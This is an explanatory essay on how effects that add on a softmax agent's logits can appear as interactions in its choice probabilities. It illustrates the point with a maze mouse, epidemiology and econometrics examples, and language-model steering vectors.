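# Why independent effects on an agent's logits can look like interactions in its choices

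## What are logits, and what does it mean for two interventions to interact?

In many artificial agents, a neural network gives each available action a numerical score, called a logit, and a fixed formula, the softmax, turns these scores into the probability of choosing each action. Researchers who want to know what influences such an agent's choices often change two things about it, first separately and then together, and compare how often it takes some action. If the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the separate effects, they may conclude that the two influences interact.

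That conclusion depends on the scale on which the researchers add the effects. Two changes can affect the scores independently and still produce an interaction in the probabilities. Epidemiologists and statisticians have known about this general problem for decades, because they study risks and choices with the same mathematics.

### A mouse at a fork

A mouse is at a fork in a maze, where one branch leads to cheese and the other to an empty corner. The mouse is a small program, loosely modelled on a maze-solving network that Alex Turner studied. Its *policy* is the rule by which it assigns a probability to each available action in a situation. At this fork it can only go to the cheese or go to the corner, so one number, the probability of going to the cheese, is enough to describe its policy there. The remaining probability is that of going to the corner.

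The network inside the mouse does not produce that number directly. It produces two logits, say 1 for the cheese and 4 for the corner. A *logit* is an unbounded score: it can be negative or very large, and the logits of the different actions need not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Writing z for a logit and exp for the exponential,

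p(cheese) = exp(z_cheese) / [exp(z_cheese) + exp(z_corner)].

For the mouse, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(4) is 54.60, which sum to 57.32. The probability of cheese is therefore 2.72/57.32, or 0.047, and the probability of the corner is 0.953. The mouse goes to the cheese on about one visit in 21. Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add to one.

The denominator contains both logits, so the probability of cheese can change when only the corner's logit moves. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress the same point for language models in *The Token Not Taken*. A language model's "actions" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the probability of each one depends on the logits of all of them, often tens of thousands or more.

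A designer can also adjust how strongly the softmax favors high logits over low ones by setting the *temperature*, T, a positive number. The agent divides all its logits by T before exponentiating them. Lowering T makes the agent more likely to choose the action with the highest logit. In the limit as T goes to zero, the mouse always heads for the corner, which is called *greedy choice*. Raising T brings the two branches closer to even odds. The mouse's temperature is 1 unless stated otherwise, which leaves its logits unchanged. Temperature can also change conclusions about an agent in ways that need separate discussion.

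The exponential in the softmax has an interpretation, based on a result that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974 and that Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) recall in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*. Suppose an agent adds an independent random error to each score and then takes the action with the highest total. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but slightly lopsided, the agent's choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax at T = 1. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which gives a rough sense of the scale of the logits. The corner's lead of 3 over the cheese is a little more than two standard deviations, so the errors overturn it only occasionally.

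### Only differences between logits matter

Adding 1000 to both of the mouse's logits does not change its behaviour. The addition multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(1000), which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The pairs (1, 4), (1001, 1004) and (−3, 0) therefore all describe the same policy. The mouse's behaviour depends only on the difference between the two logits, and in each pair the cheese's logit is 3 lower than the corner's.

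Gotthardt and Steglich study how people form and drop friendships. In their model, each person occasionally gets the chance to change one tie and uses a softmax to choose among the possible changes and the option of changing nothing. Since adding a constant to every score has no effect, they give the option of changing nothing a score of zero and measure the others against it. One could do the same for the mouse by setting the corner to 0 and the cheese to −3.

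We can recover logit differences from probabilities. Dividing the probability of cheese by the probability of the corner gives the odds of cheese against the corner, 0.0474/0.9526 = 0.0498. The natural logarithm of 0.0498 is −3, which is the cheese logit minus the corner logit. This works for any pair of actions because their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio. The logarithm of this ratio is the two actions' *pairwise log-odds*, and it equals their logit difference divided by T.

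A similarly named quantity, the *one-versus-rest log-odds* of an action with probability p, is log(p/(1−p)), which compares that action with all the others taken together. The mouse has only one alternative, the corner, so the two kinds of log-odds are equal. They would differ if it had a third option.

Statisticians use "logit" for the function log(p/(1−p)), and economists speak of "logit models" of choice. But Hydari and Iqbal warn that in work on neural networks, "logits" usually means the raw scores that go into the softmax. The mouse's logits are raw scores of this kind.

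### Drives and interventions

A *drive* is an internal influence that regularly raises the logits of actions leading to one kind of outcome. The term doesn't imply feelings or wishes. The mouse has a cheese drive and a corner drive, which raise the logits of the branches to the cheese and the corner respectively. An agent could easily acquire both drives if the cheese was always near the same corner in training, because going to either would have earned the same reward. The two drives compete only where the cheese and the corner are in different directions, as they are at the fork.

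An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an agent's input, activations or training, made to measure the effect on its behaviour. Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of a network while it computes an output. An experimenter might enlarge the cheese in the image the mouse receives, add a fixed set of numbers to the activations halfway through the network, or train the mouse further in mazes where the corner is a dead end.

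People tend to name an intervention after the drive they hope to change, which makes the two easy to confuse. But the experimenter carries out the intervention and only infers the drive. A change labelled "more cheese" may affect other logits as well as the cheese logit. Turner reports that two changes to his maze agent's activations have "roughly additive effects", but we need to know what he added up, and on what scale, before we can draw conclusions about the agent's drives from this finding.

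### Four conditions and one contrast

The standard way to find out whether two interventions alter each other's effects is a *two-by-two design*: measure the behaviour with neither intervention, with each one alone, and with both. The *interaction contrast* then combines the four measurements into a single number:

both − first alone − second alone + neither.

The contrast is the effect of the two interventions together minus the sum of their separate effects. Equivalently, it is the effect of one intervention when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. A contrast of zero means that the effects are additive on the scale of the measurement. A positive contrast means that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, and a negative contrast means that it is smaller.

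Both the design and the term are common in epidemiology. UCSF's *Interaction II* (2016), a set of lecture slides, defines the interaction contrast as a difference between differences in risk. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, work through a well-known case, the risk of lung cancer from smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The contrast is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11, or about 3 percentage points, so on this scale the two exposures reinforce each other strongly.

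VanderWeele and Knol then repeat the comparison with ratios. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these effects had multiplied, people with both exposures would have had more than 52 times the baseline risk, but they had about 41 times. The combined effect is therefore smaller on the ratio scale than the separate effects would predict, and the same holds for odds. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the result for odds can be expressed as an interaction contrast on log-odds, which is about −0.22. The same four risks therefore give a positive interaction on one scale and a negative interaction on another.

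### The puzzle

For the mouse, both scales are available at once. Let d be the cheese logit minus the corner logit, and let p be the probability of cheese. Mark each quantity with two digits, the first for the cheese intervention and the second for the corner intervention, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The contrast on logits is

d11 − d10 − d01 + d00,

and the contrast on probabilities is

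p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

Suppose the cheese intervention strengthens the cheese drive and raises the cheese logit by 2, while the corner intervention weakens the corner drive and lowers the corner logit by 2. Each effect is the same whatever else is going on.

| Condition | Cheese logit | Corner logit | Difference (d) | Probability of cheese (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.047 |
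| Cheese intervention alone | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Corner intervention alone | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | +1 | 0.731 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **+0.24** |

The contrast on logits must be zero because each intervention moves its own logit by 2, whether or not the other is present. The probabilities still show an interaction. Each intervention alone raises the mouse's visits to the cheese from 5% to 27%, or about 22 percentage points. Adding the two effects to the baseline gives a prediction of 49%, but with both interventions in place the mouse goes to the cheese 73% of the time, 24 points more than predicted.

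The two interventions act independently inside the mouse, but a researcher who recorded only its choices would seem to have strong evidence that they amplify each other. A larger sample would make that evidence look stronger, because the 24 points are not a sampling error. Gotthardt and Steglich call this a "mechanical" interaction. It comes from converting scores into probabilities and can appear even when the model contains no interaction term. In a "conceptual" interaction, one influence changes how much the other contributes to the score itself. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for logistic regression, the two-outcome counterpart of the softmax. In logistic regression, the coefficient of the interaction term measures interaction on the scale of odds ratios, not interaction in the probability itself.

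The arithmetic is correct on both scales, and the mouse does visit the cheese 73% of the time. But a claim of "an interaction" is ambiguous unless it names the scale. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two exposures both affect an outcome, the absence of interaction in risk differences implies its presence in risk ratios, and vice versa. Finding an interaction on at least one scale therefore shows little more than that both exposures have an effect.

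This matters to anyone who infers competing drives from an agent's behaviour, because two different mechanisms could explain the mouse's 24 points. In one, the corner drive suppresses the cheese drive, so weakening the corner drive strengthens the cheese drive. In the other, both drives influence the same choice, but neither affects the other's strength. The choice frequencies in the table come from the second mechanism, but a researcher who adds up percentages would infer the first.

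## How can two independent pushes on the logits look like an interaction in the choices?

With only two actions, the mouse's whole policy depends on one number, the log-odds of cheese against the corner. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_cheese) turns it into

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)],

where d and p are the logit difference and the probability of cheese, as before. This function is the *sigmoid*, named for its S shape. It is almost flat near 0 when d is very negative, climbs through one half at d = 0, and flattens out again near 1.

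Let b be the log-odds before any intervention, and suppose that one intervention adds a1 to it and the other adds a2, whether or not the other is present. The four conditions then have log-odds b, b + a1, b + a2 and b + a1 + a2. The interaction contrast of these log-odds is zero, so any interaction contrast in the probabilities comes from the shape of the logistic curve that converts log-odds to probabilities.

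### The same interventions at three baselines

In the earlier example, the mouse started at b = −3, each intervention added 2, and the contrast in probability was +0.24. In three other mazes, the corner's logit is still 4 but the cheese's logit starts at 0, 2 or 4, perhaps because the cheese is at different distances. Each intervention again adds 2.

| Baseline log-odds (b) | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Prediction from adding the effects | Contrast in probability |
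|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.220 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1.262 | −0.28 |

In the first maze the interventions seem synergistic, because each alone adds 10 percentage points but together they add 48. In the second maze they seem independent. In the third they seem redundant, because the first adds 38 points and the second adds only 10 more. A researcher who used only one maze could reach any of these three conclusions about the mouse's drives, depending on the maze, although the interventions have the same effect on the logits in all three.

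Each intervention alone takes the mouse from 50% to 88%, so adding their effects gives the 126% predicted in the last row. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the combined effect must be smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

### Slope and curvature

Differentiating the formula for p gives the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which is the rate at which the probability rises with the log-odds. The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, so adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points. At p = 0.018, the baseline in the first maze, the slope is only 0.018, and the same addition raises the probability by less than 0.2 points.

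An intervention therefore changes the probability and also moves the mouse to a part of the curve with a different slope. In the first maze, one intervention takes the mouse from a slope of 0.018 to a slope of 0.105, so the second has a larger effect than it would have alone. In the third maze, the first intervention takes the mouse from the steepest point of the curve to a flatter part, so the second has a smaller effect.

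Differentiating a second time gives the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

The last factor is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. Below one half, raising the log-odds makes the curve steeper, so two upward pushes appear to reinforce each other. Above one half, raising the log-odds makes the curve flatter, so they appear to weaken each other. The curvature is zero at one half and strongest at p = 0.21 and p = 0.79, where the log-odds are about −1.3 and +1.3.

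For small pushes a1 and a2, the contrast in probability is roughly a1 × a2 × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the middle of the range that the four conditions cover. For two pushes of 0.5 centred on p = 0.21, this rule gives 0.024, which matches the actual contrast. The rule breaks down for larger pushes because they cross parts of the curve with different curvature. For two pushes of 2 with the same centre, it gives 0.38, but the actual contrast is 0.28.

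The contrast is zero in the second maze because the mouse goes from 12% to 88%, and over that range the upward bend in the lower half of the curve exactly offsets the downward bend in the upper half. Moving the baseline in either direction would make the contrast nonzero.

### Saturation is the extreme case

*Saturation* is the flattening of the curve near probabilities of 0 and 1, where even a large change in the logits barely changes the probability. If the mouse starts with log-odds of +6, it already goes to the cheese 99.75% of the time. One push of 2 adds about 0.2 percentage points and a second adds about 0.03, even though both interventions shift the logits as much as before.

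Large pushes that cross from one flat region to the other can make the choices seem to follow a logical rule. Suppose each intervention adds 10 to the log-odds and the mouse starts at −15. Either intervention alone brings it to −5, where it still takes the cheese less than 1% of the time. Both together bring it to +5, where it takes the cheese more than 99% of the time, so the mouse seems to need both. If it starts at −5 instead, either intervention alone is enough and the second seems to do nothing. The contrast is about +0.98 in the first case and −0.98 in the second, but neither intervention changes the other's effect on the logits in either case.

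Researchers often know this problem as a "floor effect" or a "ceiling effect". Keeping measurements away from 0 and 1 makes it smaller but doesn't remove it. If the mouse's four probabilities are 0.20, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.50, none of them is near a limit. Each intervention doubles the odds of cheese and the contrast in log-odds is zero, but the contrast in probability is still about +0.03. *Stata tip 134* (Dow, Norton and Donahoe, 2019) gives a similar example with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.19. Each factor multiplies the odds by 2.11 whether or not the other is present, yet the contrast in probability is +0.04.

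In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) describe floor and ceiling effects as one form of a deeper problem, which arises whenever the measurement scale is a nonlinear function of the quantity of interest. They illustrate it with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though the car is nowhere near a maximum speed.

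### The exact contrast

A formula for the contrast that holds for pushes of any size makes it possible to say exactly when it is zero and which sign it has. Define

c = b + (a1 + a2)/2, u = (a1 + a2)/2, v = (a1 − a2)/2.

Here c is the average of the four log-odds. The log-odds are c − u with neither intervention, c + u with both, and c + v and c − v for the two single interventions.

The derivation uses the hyperbolic functions. These are sinh x = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2, which has the same sign as x; cosh x = (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2, which is at least 1 and grows as x moves away from zero in either direction; and tanh x, which is their ratio. The sigmoid of x equals 1/2 + (1/2)tanh(x/2). A standard identity for the sum of two tanh terms then gives

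p(neither) + p(both) = 1 + sinh c / (cosh c + cosh u)

for the first pair of conditions and

p(first alone) + p(second alone) = 1 + sinh c / (cosh c + cosh v)

for the second pair. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the interaction contrast:

sinh c × [1/(cosh c + cosh u) − 1/(cosh c + cosh v)].

In the first maze, c is −2, u is 2 and v is 0. The first factor is −3.63 and the bracket is −0.077, so the contrast is +0.28, as in the table.

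The contrast is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. The first factor is zero when c = 0, meaning the four conditions are centred on even odds. The bracket is zero when u and v are the same size, which happens only if a1 or a2 is zero. Two interventions that both change the logits will therefore show some interaction in the probabilities unless the baseline is exactly −(a1 + a2)/2.

If both interventions push in the same direction, u is larger in size than v and the bracket is negative, so the contrast has the opposite sign to c. It is positive when the conditions are centred below one half and negative when they are centred above it. This holds whether both pushes are towards the corner or both are towards the cheese.

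If the interventions push in opposite directions, the bracket is positive and the contrast has the same sign as c. Suppose the mouse starts with log-odds of +2, so it takes the cheese 88% of the time, and one intervention adds 2 while the other subtracts 2. The first alone raises the rate by 10 percentage points and the second alone lowers it by 38, so adding the two effects predicts a rate of 60%. But when both are present they cancel and the rate stays at 88%, so the first intervention would seem to weaken the effect of the second.

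Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, gives a similar example. The success rate is 0.6 with neither treatment, 0.8 with only the first and 0.3 with only the second, and the reader has to say what rate with both would mean no interaction. The answer is 0.5 if effects add in probability and 8/15, about 0.533, if they add in log-odds. A rate of 0.52 would therefore be a positive interaction on the first scale and a negative one on the second, and with enough data both would be statistically significant.

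### Additive choices can hide an interaction in the logits

Effects that add in probability can also look like an interaction in the logits. Suppose the mouse takes the cheese 50% of the time with neither intervention, 70% with either one and 90% with both. Each intervention adds 20 percentage points whether or not the other is present, so the contrast in probability is zero.

The corresponding log-odds are 0, 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, and their contrast is +0.50. If the interventions had acted independently on the logits, each would have multiplied the odds by 7/3, and the mouse would have taken the cheese about 84% of the time with both. The rate is 90% instead because each intervention strengthens the other's effect on the logits. The percentages don't show this interaction because the curve flattens above one half.

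Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the same possibility in research on memory, using invented but plausible data. Participants study a list of words either once or five times, and recall falls by the same amount over two days in both groups. If recall is an S-shaped function of the information stored in memory, the group that studied more may have lost more information, even though the equal drops in recall suggest that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend on how well people learned the words. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus had made the general argument decades earlier, in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), that an interaction in response probabilities may persist, disappear or reverse in the underlying quantity, depending on the function that connects the two.

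### A true interaction can appear with the wrong sign

In the examples so far, the contrast has been zero on one scale, but the two contrasts can also have opposite signs. In the third maze, b = 0 and each intervention adds 2 to the log-odds. Suppose that having both present adds a further 0.5. This is a true positive interaction, because the second intervention multiplies the odds of cheese by 7.4 when it acts alone and by 12.2 when the first is present.

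The mouse now takes the cheese 98.9% of the time with both interventions, up from 98.2%. The contrast in probability is 0.989 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500, or about −0.27, close to the −0.28 without the extra 0.5 on the logit. A researcher who compared percentages would report that the interventions weaken each other, even though they strengthen each other on the logits.

Given this baseline and these separate effects, the percentages would show a negative interaction no matter how strong the true positive interaction was. Even if the mouse took the cheese every time with both interventions, the contrast would be −0.26.

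The reverse error is possible at low baselines. In the first maze, where b = −4, suppose each intervention partly blocks the other, so that their combined effect on the log-odds is 1 less than the sum of their separate effects. The mouse then takes the cheese 27% of the time with both interventions. Adding their separate effects on the probability predicts only 22%, so the interventions still appear mildly synergistic.

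Reversals of this kind also occur in real data. The tutorial *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* analyses the political donations of 46,510 American professors. Men were more likely than women to give to a Republican presidential candidate, and professors of both sexes were more likely to do so in more Republican districts. When the tutorial fits straight lines to the probabilities, the district matters more for men, with each point of Republican lean adding 0.22 percentage points for men and 0.13 for women. When it fits sigmoids, the district matters more for women, with a slope of 0.039 on the log-odds against 0.028 for men. Republican donors were a minority in both groups, and men started higher up the curve, where the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in probability.

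The two scales sometimes agree. The same tutorial uses data on traffic stops in San Francisco, where police searched the vehicles of 1.95% of non-Black women, 3.83% of non-Black men and 7.27% of Black women. For Black men, adding the differences in probability predicts 9.2%, and adding the differences in log-odds predicts 13.6%. The actual figure was 15.6%, higher than both predictions, so the interaction is positive on both scales.

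The sigmoid cannot reverse the direction of an effect. It always rises, so an intervention that raises the log-odds must also raise the probability. If the cheese intervention makes the mouse go to the cheese more often on its own but less often when the corner intervention is present, its effect on the log-odds must also have changed direction. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction and shows that it survives any rescaling that preserves order. He argues that knowing only that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help further, because such a curve bends upwards in one part and downwards in another.

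### How econometrics met the same problem

Economists met this problem when they used logistic regression to study yes-or-no outcomes. Such a model adds up the effects of several variables on the log-odds and passes the total through the sigmoid. To test whether two variables interact, researchers include their product as an extra term and look at its coefficient, as they would in an ordinary linear regression. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that this coefficient can even have the opposite sign to the interaction in the probability. (A probit model is a close relative of the logistic model with a slightly different S-shaped curve.)

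In *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, Norton, Wang and Ai define the interaction as the rate at which one variable's effect on the probability p changes as the other variable changes. For logistic regression, this is the sum of two parts. The first is the coefficient of the product term multiplied by the slope, p(1 − p). The second is the product of the two variables' effects on the log-odds multiplied by the curvature, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). If the coefficient of the product term is zero, only the second part remains, which is the small-push rule from the mouse example. At p = 0.5 the second part is zero, so the interaction has the same sign as the coefficient. At other values of p, the second part can outweigh the first.

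Norton and colleagues report that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models, and that none interpreted the coefficient correctly. That verdict assumes the researchers wanted to know about the probability, and Grossmann says that whether they did is the question at issue.

In their own example, they modelled whether 12,365 American adults had visited a doctor's office during 2000, using a probit model with a product term for being male and being uninsured. The term's coefficient was not statistically significant, but the interaction in probability ranged from about −6 to +8 percentage points, depending on a person's other characteristics, and was statistically significant for many people. Such effects typically form a wave when plotted against the predicted probability, because the curvature changes sign at one half.

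In *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd describe a consequence for policy evaluation. Researchers often estimate a policy's effect by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the group the policy covered. This "difference in differences" is the interaction contrast. In a nonlinear model, it can differ from zero even when the policy had no effect, because the two groups started at different points on the curve.

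The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, explains the reversal with a person deciding whether to buy a house, based on how much they like it and how good an investment it is. If the buyer names a price, that price is the sum of the two values. Someone who would pay $200,000 for the pleasure of living there and expects $50,000 in profit will pay $250,000. If they expected $80,000 in profit, they would pay $280,000.

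Now suppose researchers record only the probability of buying. Someone who loves the house will almost certainly buy it, so a better investment value makes little difference, but it may persuade someone who is lukewarm. Liking the house therefore changes how much its investment value seems to matter, even though the buyer cares about investment value just as much. Simonsohn calls this a mechanical interaction rather than a conceptual one.

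Simonsohn gives a numerical example in which one unit of liking and one unit of investment value each add 1 to the log-odds of buying. For a very poor investment (−2), one unit of liking raises the probability of buying by 15 percentage points. For a somewhat better one (−1), it raises the probability by 23 points, which is 8 points more and looks like an interaction of +0.08. Between investment values of 1 and 2, the apparent interaction is −0.08. Simonsohn then adds a true positive interaction of 0.25 to the log-odds. The apparent interaction between −2 and −1 grows to +0.11, but between 1 and 2 it remains −0.08, because the flattening of the curve outweighs the true interaction.

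Simonsohn describes Ai and Norton's remedy as calculating the interaction in probability for every case and reporting the average. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, doubted that statistical tests of such effects are necessarily informative, and Simonsohn agrees that the average can mislead. For example, +0.11 and −0.08 average to +0.015, which matches neither kind of house. The problem is starker for the mouse, whose contrasts in the three mazes (+0.28, 0 and −0.28) average to exactly zero.

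## What changes when there are more than two actions?

Suppose the mouse has a third option at the fork: it can go to the cheese, go to the corner or stay where it is. With two actions, a single log-odds described its whole policy, and every misleading interaction came from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. A third action adds another source, which the logarithm of the softmax makes visible:

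log p(action) = z(action) − log(sum of exp(z) over all actions).

The first term depends only on the action's own logit. The second, the *normaliser*, is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. It is the same for every action and changes whenever any logit changes.

### Independent pushes on different actions

Suppose all three logits start at 0. One intervention adds 2 to the cheese logit, the other adds 2 to the corner logit, and neither has any other effect.

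| Condition | P(cheese) | P(corner) | P(stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cheese intervention alone | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Corner intervention alone | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
| Both | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **−0.09** | **−0.09** | **+0.18** |

The logit of staying is 0 in all four conditions, but the mouse stays on 33% of visits with neither intervention and 6% with both. Each intervention alone lowers this rate by 23 percentage points, so adding the two effects would give −12% with both. The three contrasts sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one in every condition. An interaction in one action's probability must therefore come with an opposite interaction in the probability of at least one other action.

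The contrast in log p is +0.62 for each of the three actions. All of it comes from the normaliser, which the actions share, so it cancels when we subtract one action's log-probability from another's. The contrast is therefore exactly zero for all three pairwise log-odds, which across the four conditions are 0, 2, 0 and 2 for cheese against staying, 0, 0, 2 and 2 for corner against staying, and 0, 2, −2 and 0 for cheese against corner.

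### How one logit moves every probability

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to each logit. It is 1 − p_i for the action's own logit and −p_j for the logit of another action j. Multiplying by p_i gives the softmax's *Jacobian*, the full table of its first derivatives:

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and ∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j when j is a different action.

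The first expression is the slope of the sigmoid, as in the two-action case. The second describes how much an action's probability falls when another action's logit rises. At the mouse's starting point, adding 0.1 to the cheese logit raises the probability of cheese by about 2.2 percentage points and lowers each of the other two by about 1.1.

A second differentiation gives the apparent interaction for small pushes. If one intervention adds a1 to the cheese logit and the other adds a2 to the corner logit, the contrast in the probability of staying is roughly

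2 × a1 × a2 × p(cheese) × p(corner) × p(stay).

With two actions, the sign of the contrast depended on the baseline. Here, if both pushes go in the same direction, the contrast is positive at every baseline, even for large pushes, so no choice of maze would make it vanish. This is because the first intervention reduces the probability of staying, which leaves less for the second to remove.

The same derivatives describe what happens to a set of actions S when several logits change a little. If P is the set's total probability and Δz_i is the change in logit i, then

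change in P ≈ (sum of p_i Δz_i over S) − P × (sum of p_j Δz_j over all actions).

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to study reinforcement learning in language models. In the training it analyses, a model attempts each problem several times, and the update favours the correct attempts. The set S contains the correct answers missing from the sample. The paper calls the first term "direct drift" and the second "normalization coupling". The second term can make the answers in S less likely simply because the sampled answers have become more likely.

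One simulation used a softmax over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. Training raised the total probability of the correct actions at every sample size tested. But at intermediate sample sizes, that probability became concentrated on a smaller set of correct actions, and many other correct actions ended up less likely than at the start. Someone who tracked one of those actions might conclude that training had taught the agent to avoid it.

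### One-versus-rest log-odds can fail too

For the two-action mouse, converting each choice frequency p to log(p/(1−p)) removed the misleading interaction. With three or more actions, this conversion gives the one-versus-rest log-odds:

log[p/(1−p)] = z(action) − log(sum of exp(z) over the other actions).

The log-odds of staying in the four conditions are −0.69, −2.13, −2.13 and −2.69, and their contrast is +0.87, so each intervention still seems to weaken the other's effect on staying. This non-additivity comes from the logarithm of the sum of the rival actions' exponentiated logits. It can't come from the curve that relates log-odds to probability, because converting the probabilities to log-odds has already undone that curve.

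That logarithm behaves like a soft maximum. When one alternative's logit is far above the others, the result is close to that logit, and changes in the others barely affect it. After the cheese intervention, cheese already dominates the alternatives to staying. Raising the corner logit by 2 then lowers the log-odds of staying by only 0.57, compared with 1.43 when the corner intervention acts alone.

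The one-versus-rest log-odds of cheese, however, have a contrast of exactly zero, because one intervention changes the cheese logit and the other changes a rival action's logit, which is in a separate term of the formula. Two researchers who ran the same experiment and applied the same conversion could therefore disagree, since the one who recorded visits to the cheese would find independence and the one who recorded staying would find an interaction. They would agree if they counted all three actions separately and compared them in pairs.

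### Grouping actions into outcomes

Researchers often group actions before they count them. They may record that the mouse reached the cheese without recording which way it went, or that a language model agreed to a request without recording the words it used. The odds of a group of actions against a single alternative are the sum of the group's exponentials divided by the exponential of the alternative. At a temperature of 1, the group therefore behaves like one action with the logit

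log(sum of exp(z) over the group).

Suppose a left route and a right route both lead to the cheese, and the only other option is the corner. All three logits start at 0. One intervention adds 2 to the left route's logit, and the other adds 2 to the right route's. The odds of reaching the cheese rather than the corner are 2 with neither intervention, 8.4 with either one alone and 14.8 with both. Together, the interventions raise the log-odds by 0.87 less than the sum of their separate effects, so they seem partly redundant.

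The two interventions seem redundant because the grouped score weights each route's logit by that route's share of visits to the cheese. At the start, each route accounts for half of the visits, so a small increase in either logit raises the grouped score by half that amount. After the first intervention, the left route accounts for 88% of the visits, so a small increase in the right route's logit raises the grouped score by only 12% of that amount. An intervention that raised both routes' logits equally would avoid this problem, because it would add the same amount to the grouped score whatever the other intervention did.

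Even a one-letter answer can be a group of tokens, because a model's vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same letter, such as upper- and lower-case versions with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to reply with the letter A or B. For Llama 3.1, they found seven tokens that counted as "A" and added up their probabilities. An intervention that shifts probability among these tokens changes their weights in the grouped logit and can alter the measured effect of a second intervention.

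### When a rising logit means a falling probability

An intervention can raise an action's logit and still make that action less likely if another action's logit rises more. With three actions, the same intervention can make an action more likely at low strength and less likely at high strength.

Let the mouse's logits start at −4 for the cheese, −1 for the corner and 0 for staying. For each unit of strength, an intervention adds 2 to the cheese logit and 1 to the corner logit.

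| Strength | Cheese logit | Corner logit | Stay logit | P(cheese) | P(corner) | P(stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The corner's logit rises steadily, but its probability peaks at a strength of 2 and then falls back to its starting value. The probability rises while the main alternative is staying, whose logit doesn't change, and falls once the main alternative is the cheese, whose logit rises twice as fast as the corner's.

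This can produce an extreme interaction in a two-by-two design. For example, if two separate interventions each have the effect of strength 2, either one alone raises visits to the corner from 27% to 58%, but with both the rate is 27% again. The contrast is −0.62, and the second intervention appears to reverse the effect of the first, even though their effects on all the logits are additive. Such a reversal was good evidence of a change in the log-odds when the mouse had two actions, but it is much weaker evidence about the logits when there are three.

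In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that this rise and fall is the normal pattern in a simplified language model. They study steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers multiply by a steering strength, α, and add to a network's internal activations to change its behaviour.

In their simplified model, each context has its own vector, and a matrix converts that vector directly into logits, with no further layers in between. They divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping sets of tokens, which they call concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Two assumptions support the main theorem:

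- A token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- Training has reproduced these probabilities perfectly.

The steering vector is the average vector of some contexts that express the target concept, minus the average of an equal number that do not. Adding it with strength α raises the logit of each token z by α × M(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share. Here M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second. It is the rate at which the token's logit grows with steering. The steered probability of a token is then proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(αM(z)), and its slope is

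p(z) × [M(z) − average M],

where the average weights every token by its current probability.

A token gains probability while its growth rate is above this average and loses probability once its rate is below it. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with higher growth rates, so the average rises as α increases and overtakes every rate exactly once, except the highest and the lowest. Each token's probability therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest growth rate gain probability throughout and those with the lowest lose it throughout (Theorem 3.3). Tokens in the target concept peak at greater strengths than tokens outside it. A peak can be at a negative strength, in which case positive steering only makes the token less likely.

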